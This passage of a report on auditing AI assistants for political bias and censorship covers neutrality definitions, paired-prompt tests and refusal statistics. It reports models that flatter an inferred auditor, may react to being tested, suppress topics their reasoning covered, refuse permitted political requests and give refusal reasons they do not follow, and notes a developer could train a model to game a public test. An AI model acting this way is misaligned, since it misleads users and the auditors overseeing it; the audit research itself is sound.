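The argument against a neutral default is sound, but an auditor can still identify some bias without a theory of the perfect answer, just as an investigator could catch a search engine exempting its own service without a theory of the perfect ranking. An assistant that explains internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, for example, has left out a central and undisputed fact. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry and regard many biases as harmless. The harmful ones, in their account, misrepresent the world, treat people unfairly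 or come from a faulty process. Omitting the Great Firewall misrepresents the world, and instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation is a faulty process.

An auditor can also use an assistant's own answers as the baseline. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depend on whether the question is in Armenian or Azerbaijani. An auditor can establish that inconsistency without deciding which country the territory belongs to, but can't tell from it which answer the developer should correct.

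These methods work best on narrow questions, because on a broad one somebody has to decide which facts the answer needed. An intent standard partly avoids this problem, since an investigator can compare a new version with the old one or with the company's published guidelines and ask why they differ. ZwillGen would use the company's advertising as the baseline and ask whether the company can support its claims. Neither approach would catch a slant present from an assistant's first version if the developer had made no promises.

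### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

Political philosophers similarly dispute whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' religions and ways of life. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one view of the good life over another. It is neutral in effect if nothing it does makes people more likely to adopt one view than another, or if it compensates for any such influence.

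Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in aim but dismissed neutrality of effect as impracticable. Free speech and compulsory schooling help some ways of life win followers and make others harder to sustain. A sect that depends on keeping its children ignorant of the outside world will struggle in a country that teaches them their rights, even if no official wishes the sect harm. Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract such influences, or even to work out how far they reach.

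Joseph Raz's demanding definition of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) combines intent and effect. A neutral party helps or hinders each side equally, and does so because the effect is equal. Raz did not think governments had to be neutral about how people should live, but he allowed that neutrality can be a matter of degree. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) builds on that point, arguing that developers can approximate neutrality even though they cannot achieve it.

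For an assistant, strict neutrality of effect would mean that talking to it changed nobody's politics. Researchers can measure this more easily than Rawls could have measured a constitution's influence. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several models. The conversations moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

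A developer could train a model until it no longer shifted users' opinions. Stray argues that this would be a mistake, because the training would penalise good arguments as much as manipulation. The model would learn to keep people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding information or lying. So the main objection to making an assistant neutral in effect is that the developer would have to filter more to achieve it.

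This objection does not apply to all effect standards. An auditor can measure what an assistant gives its users and ignore what they later believe. A developer can give both sides the same access to information without trying to keep their opinions in balance.

### Equal treatment of paired requests

Most tests of equal treatment rely on paired prompts, two requests that differ in one feature. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One request might be written from a Democratic perspective on healthcare, and the other from a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers together, and would give a low score for even-handedness if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. It also recorded refusals and whether an answer acknowledged opposing views.

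Anthropic's test of even-handedness gave scores of 97% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% to Grok 4, 95% to Claude Opus 4.1, 94% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% to GPT-5 and 66% to Llama 4. The small differences at the top mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. It also tested only single answers, mostly about American politics.

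The low score for Llama 4 depends partly on the grader. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, whereas Claude required comparable substance in both answers. Even so, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

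Whoever writes the pairs for a paired test has to decide which disputes are open, because an assistant that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score well even though the essay supporting the claim would mislead readers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a similar method with a finer grading scale. Its automated judge compares answers on counterpart topics, one associated with the left and one with the right, scores the difference from 0 to 2 and records which side the answers favour. The judge also checks what an answer leaves out or puts first, so it can catch omissions that a count of refusals would miss.

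Auditors can also hold the question constant and vary the person asking. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 American ChatGPT users just before the November midterm elections. Each asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers used the variation between repeated answers without memory as their baseline for chance differences. Turning memory on moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant seems to have come mostly from emphasis.

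This complicates any audit from a fresh account, and the auditor may affect the answers too. Models usually score on the political left when given a fixed questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) attribute part of that result to models adapting their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

### Comparing each answer with a written standard

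OpenAI built its test around its own idea of a good answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions running from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
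- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. The test measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's standard, and someone at OpenAI had to decide which views were legitimate enough that omitting them would count against the model.

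OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test excluded web search, so it did not examine which sources ChatGPT tends to use.

Tests of the same company's models have produced very different results. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test in which the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Chalmers researchers found that GPT mostly produced neutral, balanced texts. These tests used different questions, countries and possibly model versions, so they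 do not strictly contradict each other. But a company that may choose its own test can choose one that makes its model look more neutral.

### Asking the public

Another approach is to let users judge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On average, people rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's.

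When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. The study's best evidence is that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the direction of the slant, since partisans have reason to disagree. But the study measured perceptions, and Hall concedes that a correct answer may seem slanted and a neutral-sounding one may be wrong. Hall also suspects that even saying "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as bias.

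Stray would instead survey people on each side of a dispute, asking whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. For him, the best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning that equal shares of each side approve of it and that share is as high as possible. He adapted the idea from Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in terms that all the major participants can accept. He justifies this approach by arguing that people with opposing opinions deserve equal respect, whatever the merits of their opinions.

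Someone has to decide who the sides are for this baseline, though it doesn't require a neutral observer. Stray thinks testers could consider perhaps three to five groups at most, and he would include only positions that many people hold or that affect many people. He would normally leave flat-earth arguments out of an answer about the shape of the earth, but might include them if the user is a flat-earther. Someone could exploit the method by making a fringe view look popular. On the most bitterly disputed subjects, such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, Stray accepts that only 20% of each side might approve of the best answer, because partisans tend to see bias even in careful reporting.

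Surveys are also expensive. Stray expects that models could learn to predict how each side would judge an answer, as reward models predict raters' choices. Hall was less hopeful in 2025 and said that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

### Accuracy and consistent judgement

An auditor could instead compare answers with what experts believe. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes a company's attempt to do this with automated judges that learn from the assessments of a bipartisan panel of specialists. Expert agreement is a good baseline for whether a vaccine works but a poor one for whether a tax is fair, since expertise does not settle questions of value. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) recommends accuracy on matters of fact and neutrality on most lawful questions of value. This division is sensible, though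 many political questions involve both facts and values.

Rozado and Tetlock have since tried to measure the two separately. Their proposal, as set out in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, scores a model's viewpoint preference (VP), its tendency to favour some people, institutions or opinions, and its epistemic integrity (EI), which covers accurate recall, sound forecasting and fair handling of evidence. They combine the scores:

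ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with perfect integrity has zero bias however strong its preferences are, because those preferences presumably follow the evidence, while a model with zero integrity has its whole preference counted as bias. Rozado and Tetlock complain that most studies measure only who comes off better, an approach they liken to disparate impact.

They prefer what they call turnabout tests, in which a model judges the same material with the political cue reversed. Across thirty models, changing the politics of the person behind a piece of work, such as a mathematical proof or a CV, produced only a modest average asymmetry in favour of the left, which was smaller in more capable models. When the evidence itself concerned politics, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the asymmetry was larger and more capable models did no better. Instructions to ignore political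 cues reduced the asymmetry but did not remove it. These results are hard to explain by respect for the facts alone, since the material is otherwise identical.

### The death penalty under each definition

One question in the Stanford study was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Alibaba's model recommended abolition on the grounds that execution allows no second chance. A Google model prompted to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. An evidence-led answer might instead report that courts have cleared some prisoners on death row, and that a National Research Council committee concluded in 2012 that existing research could not show whether capital punishment affects murder rates. An evasive answer might say only that the issue is complex.

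| Definition | Answer most likely to count as neutral |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of paired requests | Any of them, depending on how the assistant handles the opposite request |
| Stray's equal approval | Google's two-sided answer |
| Perceived slant | Google's answer, or perhaps the evasive one |
| Expert consensus | The evidence-led answer |
| Rozado and Tetlock's formula | Any of them, if the assistant weighs evidence consistently |

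An assistant could pass a paired test made up only of essay requests by writing equally good essays for and against the death penalty, yet still recommend abolition whenever a user asked its opinion. Anthropic's test includes opinion questions, which would probably reveal this.

If 55% of each side approve of Google's answer, while 85% of abolitionists and 10% of their opponents approve of Alibaba's, Google's answer is clearly more neutral under Stray's definition. A third answer approved by 70% of abolitionists and 60% of their opponents would be more popular with both sides than Google's, but a strict demand for equal approval would rule it out. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and on that looser reading the third answer would win.

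The evidence-led answer may look left-leaning to the public, because both of its facts count against the death penalty. An expert would be more likely to object to Google's answer if its case for execution treated deterrence as proven. But expert consensus can't settle whether a murderer deserves to die, so it covers only part of the question.

Under Rozado and Tetlock's formula, Alibaba's model could give its one-sided answer and still get a low bias score. With a preference of 0.8 and an integrity score of 0.9, its bias would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. Lowering the score for integrity is reasonable when a preference follows from evidence. But a preference for abolition rests largely on values, so a model's skill at weighing studies is no reason to excuse it.

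## Measuring what assistants withhold

Auditors test for political slant by grading an assistant's answers. When the assistant refuses, they have no answer to grade, so they count refusals instead. In a black-box audit, they do this without access to the system's internals.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant refuses more questions about one political party than about its rival.

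1. Choose the topics before seeing any replies, so that nobody can keep only those that show a gap. They might include each party's donors, court cases and tax plans. For their broader audit, Dai and colleagues took 401 subjects from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web.
2. Write the questions as paired prompts, changing only the party's name. The facts have to match as well as the words. A question about one party's fraud conviction has no partner if the rival has never had one.
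3. Ask each question several times, because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer on one try and refuse on the next. Then repeat the whole set in other languages and on later dates.
4. Classify the replies. People label a sample as answers, refusals, deflections or partial answers, with the parties' names blanked out. Software sorts the rest, and people check its work on a fresh sample.
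5. Compare the two parties' rates.
6. Report how large a gap chance alone could produce, and list every reply the auditor left out.

### Thirty-six refusals against twelve

The auditor asks 200 questions about each party. The assistant refuses 36 about the first and 12 about the second.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of answer rates | 82% ÷ 94% | 0.87 |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 18% ÷ 6% | 3 |
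| Difference in refusal rates | 18% − 6% | 12 points |
| Difference in standard errors (z) | 0.12 ÷ 0.0325 | about 3.7 |

The last row tests whether luck could explain the gap. The assistant refused 48 of all 400 questions, or 12%. If it treated the parties alike, the gap between two sets of 200 would still vary from audit to audit, with a standard error of

√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0325

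Luck would produce a gap as large as 0.12 about twice in 10,000 audits.

The assistant passes the four-fifths rule even though it refuses three times as many questions about one party as about the other. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 between the two answer rates suggests adverse impact. The rule comes from hiring, where employers often turn away most applicants. An employer that hired 6% of one group and 18% of another would have a ratio of 0.33 and fail. An assistant answers nearly all questions, so its answer rates are close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. This one could refuse 49 questions about the first party and still pass.

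When refusals are common, the refusal ratio is misleading. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, a small open model, what should be done in cases such as a request for housing assistance. The model refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The refusal ratio is only 1.76, but the model answered two prompts about North Koreans and 27 about Americans, an answer ratio of 0.07.

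A statistically significant gap can also be trivial. With 20,000 questions per party, refusal rates of 6.6% and 6.0% would give a z of about 2.5, although the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, or six questions in a thousand. In the worked example, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18.

Repeated questions can inflate z. If the 200 questions were really 40 questions asked five times each, and the assistant nearly always treated the repeats alike, the audit would contain only about 40 independent observations per party. The corrected z would be about 1.7, below the two standard errors that courts commonly look for. An auditor who tests 50 topics separately should also expect two or three gaps of at least two standard errors by chance.

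Pairing can strengthen the result. If the assistant refused both versions of 12 questions and only the first party's version of 24 others, every pair with different outcomes went against the same party. McNemar's test, which uses only those pairs, then gives a z of 4.9. Readers can calculate any of these measures if the auditor publishes the counts.

### When only the country changes

Liu and colleagues studied models developed in China using closely matched requests. They wrote 72 lawful, peaceful political requests that a citizen might make, such as help with a petition. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or invented cities, and only the place names and the word for the government changed. Models from four Chinese developers refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign country and 28.5% of those about invented places. The invented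 cities were a control for whether naming just any place sets off the refusals, which it does not. The Chinese model Kimi supplied a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user towards official channels when the petition was in China.

The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they asked for help organising other people. The Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in its support. An audit that tested only critical requests would have missed this sensitivity to organising. The models also refused 41.7% of requests that criticised the government but did not involve organising.

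American developers' models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so the sensitivity to China is not confined to Chinese companies. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for harmful political requests than for harmful non-political ones. But this result rests on only eight models, a weakness that more prompts would not fix. Shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the models produces a difference at least as large 24% of the time, and leaving out two of the American models removes the difference.

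The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers more American models. The Board rules on Meta's moderation decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models, including one from Meta, to make protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly use them.

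The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The ratio of the answer rates, 66% to 86%, is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models and places, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places (95% interval 2.75 to 27). The interval is wide partly because the Board compared only ten places, although it collected 13,524 replies in the whole study.

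The models behind the average also differed widely from one another. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% for the permissive places and 24% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones. When asked for a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles, it made one five times out of five, but it never made one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

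One table in the Board's report gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate on Taiwan, but according to the text, the model never refused such requests. Several rows in the table are probably labeled with the wrong models' names, which would explain the mismatch.

### Auditing the same assistant again

An audit describes an assistant on the day of the test, and Dai and colleagues' fortnightly Wikipedia test shows how much can change afterwards. In the summer of 2025, overall refusal rates were low, at 1.2% for GPT-5, 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1, and 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek. On the 20 topics censored in China, however, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise.

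Such jumps can rest on very few pages. GPT-5's jump on abortion that September came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose a week later, and the researchers tested whether this was chance by giving the model several pages another hundred times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds, when it was given each page only once per round.

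The researchers estimate that weekly checks of DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, and that repeating every prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance could raise that cost a hundredfold.

New models also word their refusals differently. Dai and colleagues detect refusals with software that searches for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and they had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. Results go out of date just as fast. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the paired political requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%. Refusal rates this low are a poor measure of slant. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at nearly the same rate, 8% and 7%, but scored 91% and 82% for even-handedness.

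### Replies that look like answers

Dai and colleagues counted only open refusals in their refusal rates, because finding replies that summarised a page, cut passages from it or stopped partway meant reading hundreds of replies by hand. Liu and colleagues' audit shows how much that choice can matter. The Chinese models in the audit deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. When only open refusals were counted, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about elsewhere was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the Chinese gap, but it was still smaller than the English one.

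Strict counting also has a drawback. The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral about its target. It also counted a reply to a yes-or-no question about a leader as a refusal if the reply gave both sides equal weight without choosing one, though many people would call that reply neutral. The Board at least applied the rule consistently. It tuned its sorting software on 1,090 replies that people had labelled, and the software then matched human judgement on 97% of 390 new ones.

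Counting refusals does not reveal facts missing from a fluent answer. To find those, an auditor needs a reference text to compare the answer with. Asking a model to repeat a Wikipedia page provides a perfect reference, since the auditor knows what every sentence of the reply should be, but few users make that request.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used a model's own reasoning as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the company's interface for programmers returned both. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that the Chinese authorities have censored, and in early 2025 asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. Twelve requests got an error message or a blank. For the rest, the researchers calculated

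relevance = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

Seventy-two answers scored zero, meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic and the answer used none of its words. Counting only refusals gives a suppression rate of 1.9%, and adding the 72 answers raises it to 13%. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2022 Nord Stream pipeline leak, produced a refusal or a score of zero.

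The score is crude because an answer can name the topic and say nothing useful about it, or discuss it fully in other words. The researchers therefore also fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On questions about particular events, R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency" and "fact". On broader issues, they more often used words such as "innovation", which is common in the Communist Party's newspaper.

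V3 is a doubtful reference because it comes from the same company as R1 and may have restrictions of its own. It may also have treated the reasoning as a document to review. That could explain why the term most often "missing" from R1's answers was the Chinese word for "review" or "comment".

### Refusals that auditors throw away

Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring because a one-line apology has no content to grade. Kashif and colleagues measured what this removes, using 720 replies from three small open models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a present or past mental illness. The usual filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1. Half of the test asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. In that half, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

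Putting the refusals back did not reveal the disparity. The researchers ran seven tools that each score one reply at a time. Those that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased, so North Koreans appeared to be treated better than when the refusals were left out. One tool, a list of offensive words called HurtLex, seemed to detect the gap, but only because the list includes "can", which matched "I can't".

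The filter initially missed part of the disparity because it searched for straight apostrophes, and Llama had written 20 of its refusals about North Koreans with curly ones. When the researchers corrected this, the refusal ratio in the other half of the test rose from 1.15 to 1.76.

They recommend that auditors publish each group's refusal rate beside the bias scores for completed answers, with a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. The evidence for a disparity comes from one small model, and its refusals about North Korea may reflect caution about sanctions as well as prejudice. The point about deletion holds for any audit in which a model refuses one group more than another.

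Election research has the same problem. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) could include only models that gave percentages for the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give one for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, so the remaining models were not a random selection.

An auditor can at least work out how much the missing replies might matter. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) measured how far a user's stated politics moved a model's answers on a five-point scale. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was about 0.6 points, but many replies were missing. Filling them in with the most extreme values in each direction gave a possible gap of −0.05 to 1.15, so the true gap could have been zero. GPT-6 Luna answered almost everything, and its range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

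### Who is asking, and how

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also show that a refusal rate can depend on the user. They gave each model the same survey questions with different invented user biographies. On the first attempt, Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time when the biography was conservative and 3.1% when it was liberal. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time when it was conservative, 16.2% when it was liberal, and 11.9% when it was politically neutral. GPT-6 Luna showed no large difference. An audit from a blank account would miss these differences.

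The wording of a question also affects the results. When the researchers replaced a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" and changed nothing else, the open-weight models switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of question pairs and the closed models in 4.2%. Two careful auditors could therefore get different results from questions that each considered neutral.

Survey questions and pasted biographies are also unlike ordinary conversation, and a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Törnberg and Schimmel probed for this by asking models which answer the questioner wanted to hear and then asking for their own, though the replies are only a clue to whether a model is doing this.

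The studies also differ in how they accessed the models. The Oversight Board reached its ten models through cloud services, switched off their extra safety filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly. This was a reasonable way to study the underlying models, but the results do not show what someone using the companies' apps would see. Dai and colleagues came closer to ChatGPT by combining GPT's replies with the results of OpenAI's moderation filter, but this still leaves out the app's system prompt and its memory of the user.

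### Testing filters on their own

Stranisci and colleagues tested filters on the same sentences, separately from any assistant. The disparities went beyond mentions of transgender people. Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 30.1% of the sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% of the others. A list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so these may have come largely from pornographic text or shared one listed word. Nationality alone is less likely to explain the high rates.

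The researchers compared groups only within the 72,659 sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, so these rates do not show how often the filters would flag ordinary writing about women. Human readers would have kept most of the flagged text, but the share they would have kept is not an estimate of how much good text the filters remove overall, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two readers agreed on 85% of their decisions.

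Auditing filters separately cannot show what reaches a user, because a developer may use different thresholds, combine several filters or use none of the ones tested.

### What the audits show about cause and intention

If a paired audit changes only the country and refusals rise from 24% to 86%, the change of country caused the rise. The audit doesn't show why the model reacts that way. Liu and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the models cannot tell criticism from organising. When asked to label requests instead of acting on them, three of the Chinese models correctly labelled 95.2% of the political criticism as involving no organising. It remains possible that developers are over-cautious about the regulator, that the effects of safety training have spread to neighbouring subjects, or that the training data contains a lot of state media.

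The Oversight Board's evidence about why models refuse is weaker because the countries it compares differ in more than their laws. A protester in Saudi Arabia runs a greater risk than one in Chile, and a model trained to protect users might refuse for that reason. Local law also poorly explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan but 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

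Training data can produce such effects without anyone at the company choosing them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a May 2026 *Nature* study of how government-influenced text in other languages affects American models. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

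Qiu and colleagues' comparison rules out DeepSeek's ignorance of the topic in the 72 cases where its reasoning covered a topic and its answer did not. It does not show who or what removed the topic. China's rules make a deliberate restriction plausible, but that inference is based on the rules rather than the answers.

The reasons models give for refusing are poor evidence of anyone's purpose, but an auditor can check them against what the models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it made none about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made them about Trump. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. In both cases the model was not following its stated rule, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

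Dates can also help an investigator find the right records. GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel rose during two weeks when the war in Gaza was prominent in the news. OpenAI may have changed a policy, tested one on a single model or released an unrelated update. Dai and colleagues cannot tell which, but anyone with the power to demand OpenAI's change log could ask for the entries from those two weeks.

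## Which standard works in an audit of a deployed assistant

An auditor can find that an assistant treats two parties differently by counting its refusals, but the count may not explain why. The company's records can reveal a motive, though they may not show whether any user got a worse answer. The auditor must therefore decide which evidence to require for a verdict. Even a fair standard is of little use unless auditors can apply it to an assistant that may change next week.

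### What makes a standard workable

The intent and effect standards have different practical strengths.

| Criterion | Judging by intent | Judging by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | System prompts, rater instructions, change logs, staff messages | An account and a set of questions |
| Cost | Mostly investigators' and lawyers' time | Mostly model fees and people to check replies |
| Repeatability after an update | Each change needs a new inquiry into its reasons | Anyone can ask the same questions again |
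| Ease of evasion | Staff avoid writing reasons down | The developer trains the model to pass the test |
| Risk of false accusation | The auditor reads a bad motive into an innocent record | The auditor blames the company for luck or for a justified refusal |
| Legal durability | Courts accept it for discrimination, but deliberate political choices may be protected speech | US agencies have abandoned much of it, while some US statutes and EU rules keep it |

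An effect audit is easy to start, but it takes time to repeat. Dai and colleagues need about ten days for each round of their Wikipedia test, so they could miss a change that a company reverses within a few days. They have put their questions and code online, which lets others check the results but would also let a developer train a model to repeat those particular pages while still refusing similar ones. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some questions private and comparing the results on the private and public questions.

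A wrong accusation is harder to rebut when it concerns intent rather than effect. A company accused of refusing more questions about one party can rerun the questions and check, but to answer an accusation of political hostility it has to disprove a state of mind. An auditor should therefore want stronger evidence before accusing a company of hostility.

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* raises a constitutional doubt about effect tests. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and some lawyers now suspect that requiring companies to correct racial disparities is itself unlawful discrimination. The chapter suggests either an exception for AI or a narrow reading of such rulings for both human and machine decisions, and favors the second. These doubts matter less to a company that audits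 its own assistant for political disparities, or to a private buyer that writes an effect test into a contract.

### One gap, three possible causes

The assistant refused 36 of 200 questions about Party A and 12 of 200 matched questions about its rival, Party B. The gap of 12 percentage points is too large to be luck, but it could have any of three causes.

- A line in the system prompt: someone at the deployer has told the assistant not to discuss Party A's donors or court cases.
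- A safety classifier: Party A campaigns for gun ownership, so draft answers about it often contain words such as "rifle" and "ammunition". A classifier meant to stop help with weapons blocks many of these drafts, even though the questions differ only in the party's name.
- A skew in the training data: much of the web text that mentions Party A also contains threats, and after safety training the model tends to refuse when the party's name appears.

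An auditor judging by effect would find the same gap in all three cases and call it a fault unless the company could justify it, while one judging by intent would reach different verdicts.

| Cause | Verdict on intent | Possible error in judging intent | Possible error in judging effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fault | The auditor never sees the prompt, or mistakes obedience to a court order for favouritism | The auditor tests the developer's model without the deployer's prompt and finds no gap |
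| Safety classifier | No fault | The auditor leaves harmless answers blocked | The auditor condemns refusals that prevented harm |
| Training data | No fault | The auditor finds an engineer's hostile joke about Party A and treats it as the cause | The auditor blames the deployer for the developer's model |

The audit would instead find fault with the classifier if the company's own tests had shown the gap before launch and the rule counted knowing about the gap as intending it.

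With the company's help, an auditor can separate the causes by switching off one component at a time and asking all 400 questions again. Suppose that without the classifier, refusals about Party A fall from 36 to 14 and refusals about Party B stay at 12. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to one, so the classifier accounts for nearly all of it. This method can miss the cause if two components block the same answers, because switching off either one alone would change nothing. The auditor should therefore also switch them off together.

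An outsider can sometimes do part of this. OpenAI offers its moderation filter as a separate service, so Dai and colleagues could test it on the same pages as the models. GPT-5 returned some refusals as coded error messages and others as ordinary sentences, and the two kinds may come from different mechanisms. Given Camargo's proof, this evidence is only suggestive.

### Making the company explain the gap

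An auditor can apply the three burden-shifting steps of a disparate impact claim to an assistant, with some changes.

The first change is to the size of the gap that starts the process. This assistant passes the four-fifths rule, so an auditor needs a different threshold. One option is to require an explanation when the whole 95% interval for the gap in refusal rates is above five percentage points. Here the interval runs from about 6 to 18 points, so the gap qualifies. The choice of five points is a judgement, and the auditor should publish it before asking any questions.

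The company must then identify the component responsible and justify it. Suppose the company names its weapons classifier and shows that the classifier stops 95 of 100 test requests for help with making weapons. This result means the classifier is useful in general but does not justify the refusals in question. The auditor therefore has reviewers read the 22 drafts about Party A that only the classifier blocked. If 20 of them contain nothing the company's weapons policy forbids, the company's justification applies to only two of the 22 refusals.

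Next, the auditor looks for a less restrictive alternative, such as a classifier that judges the whole draft instead of reacting to single words. The company runs the old and new versions on the political questions and the weapons requests.

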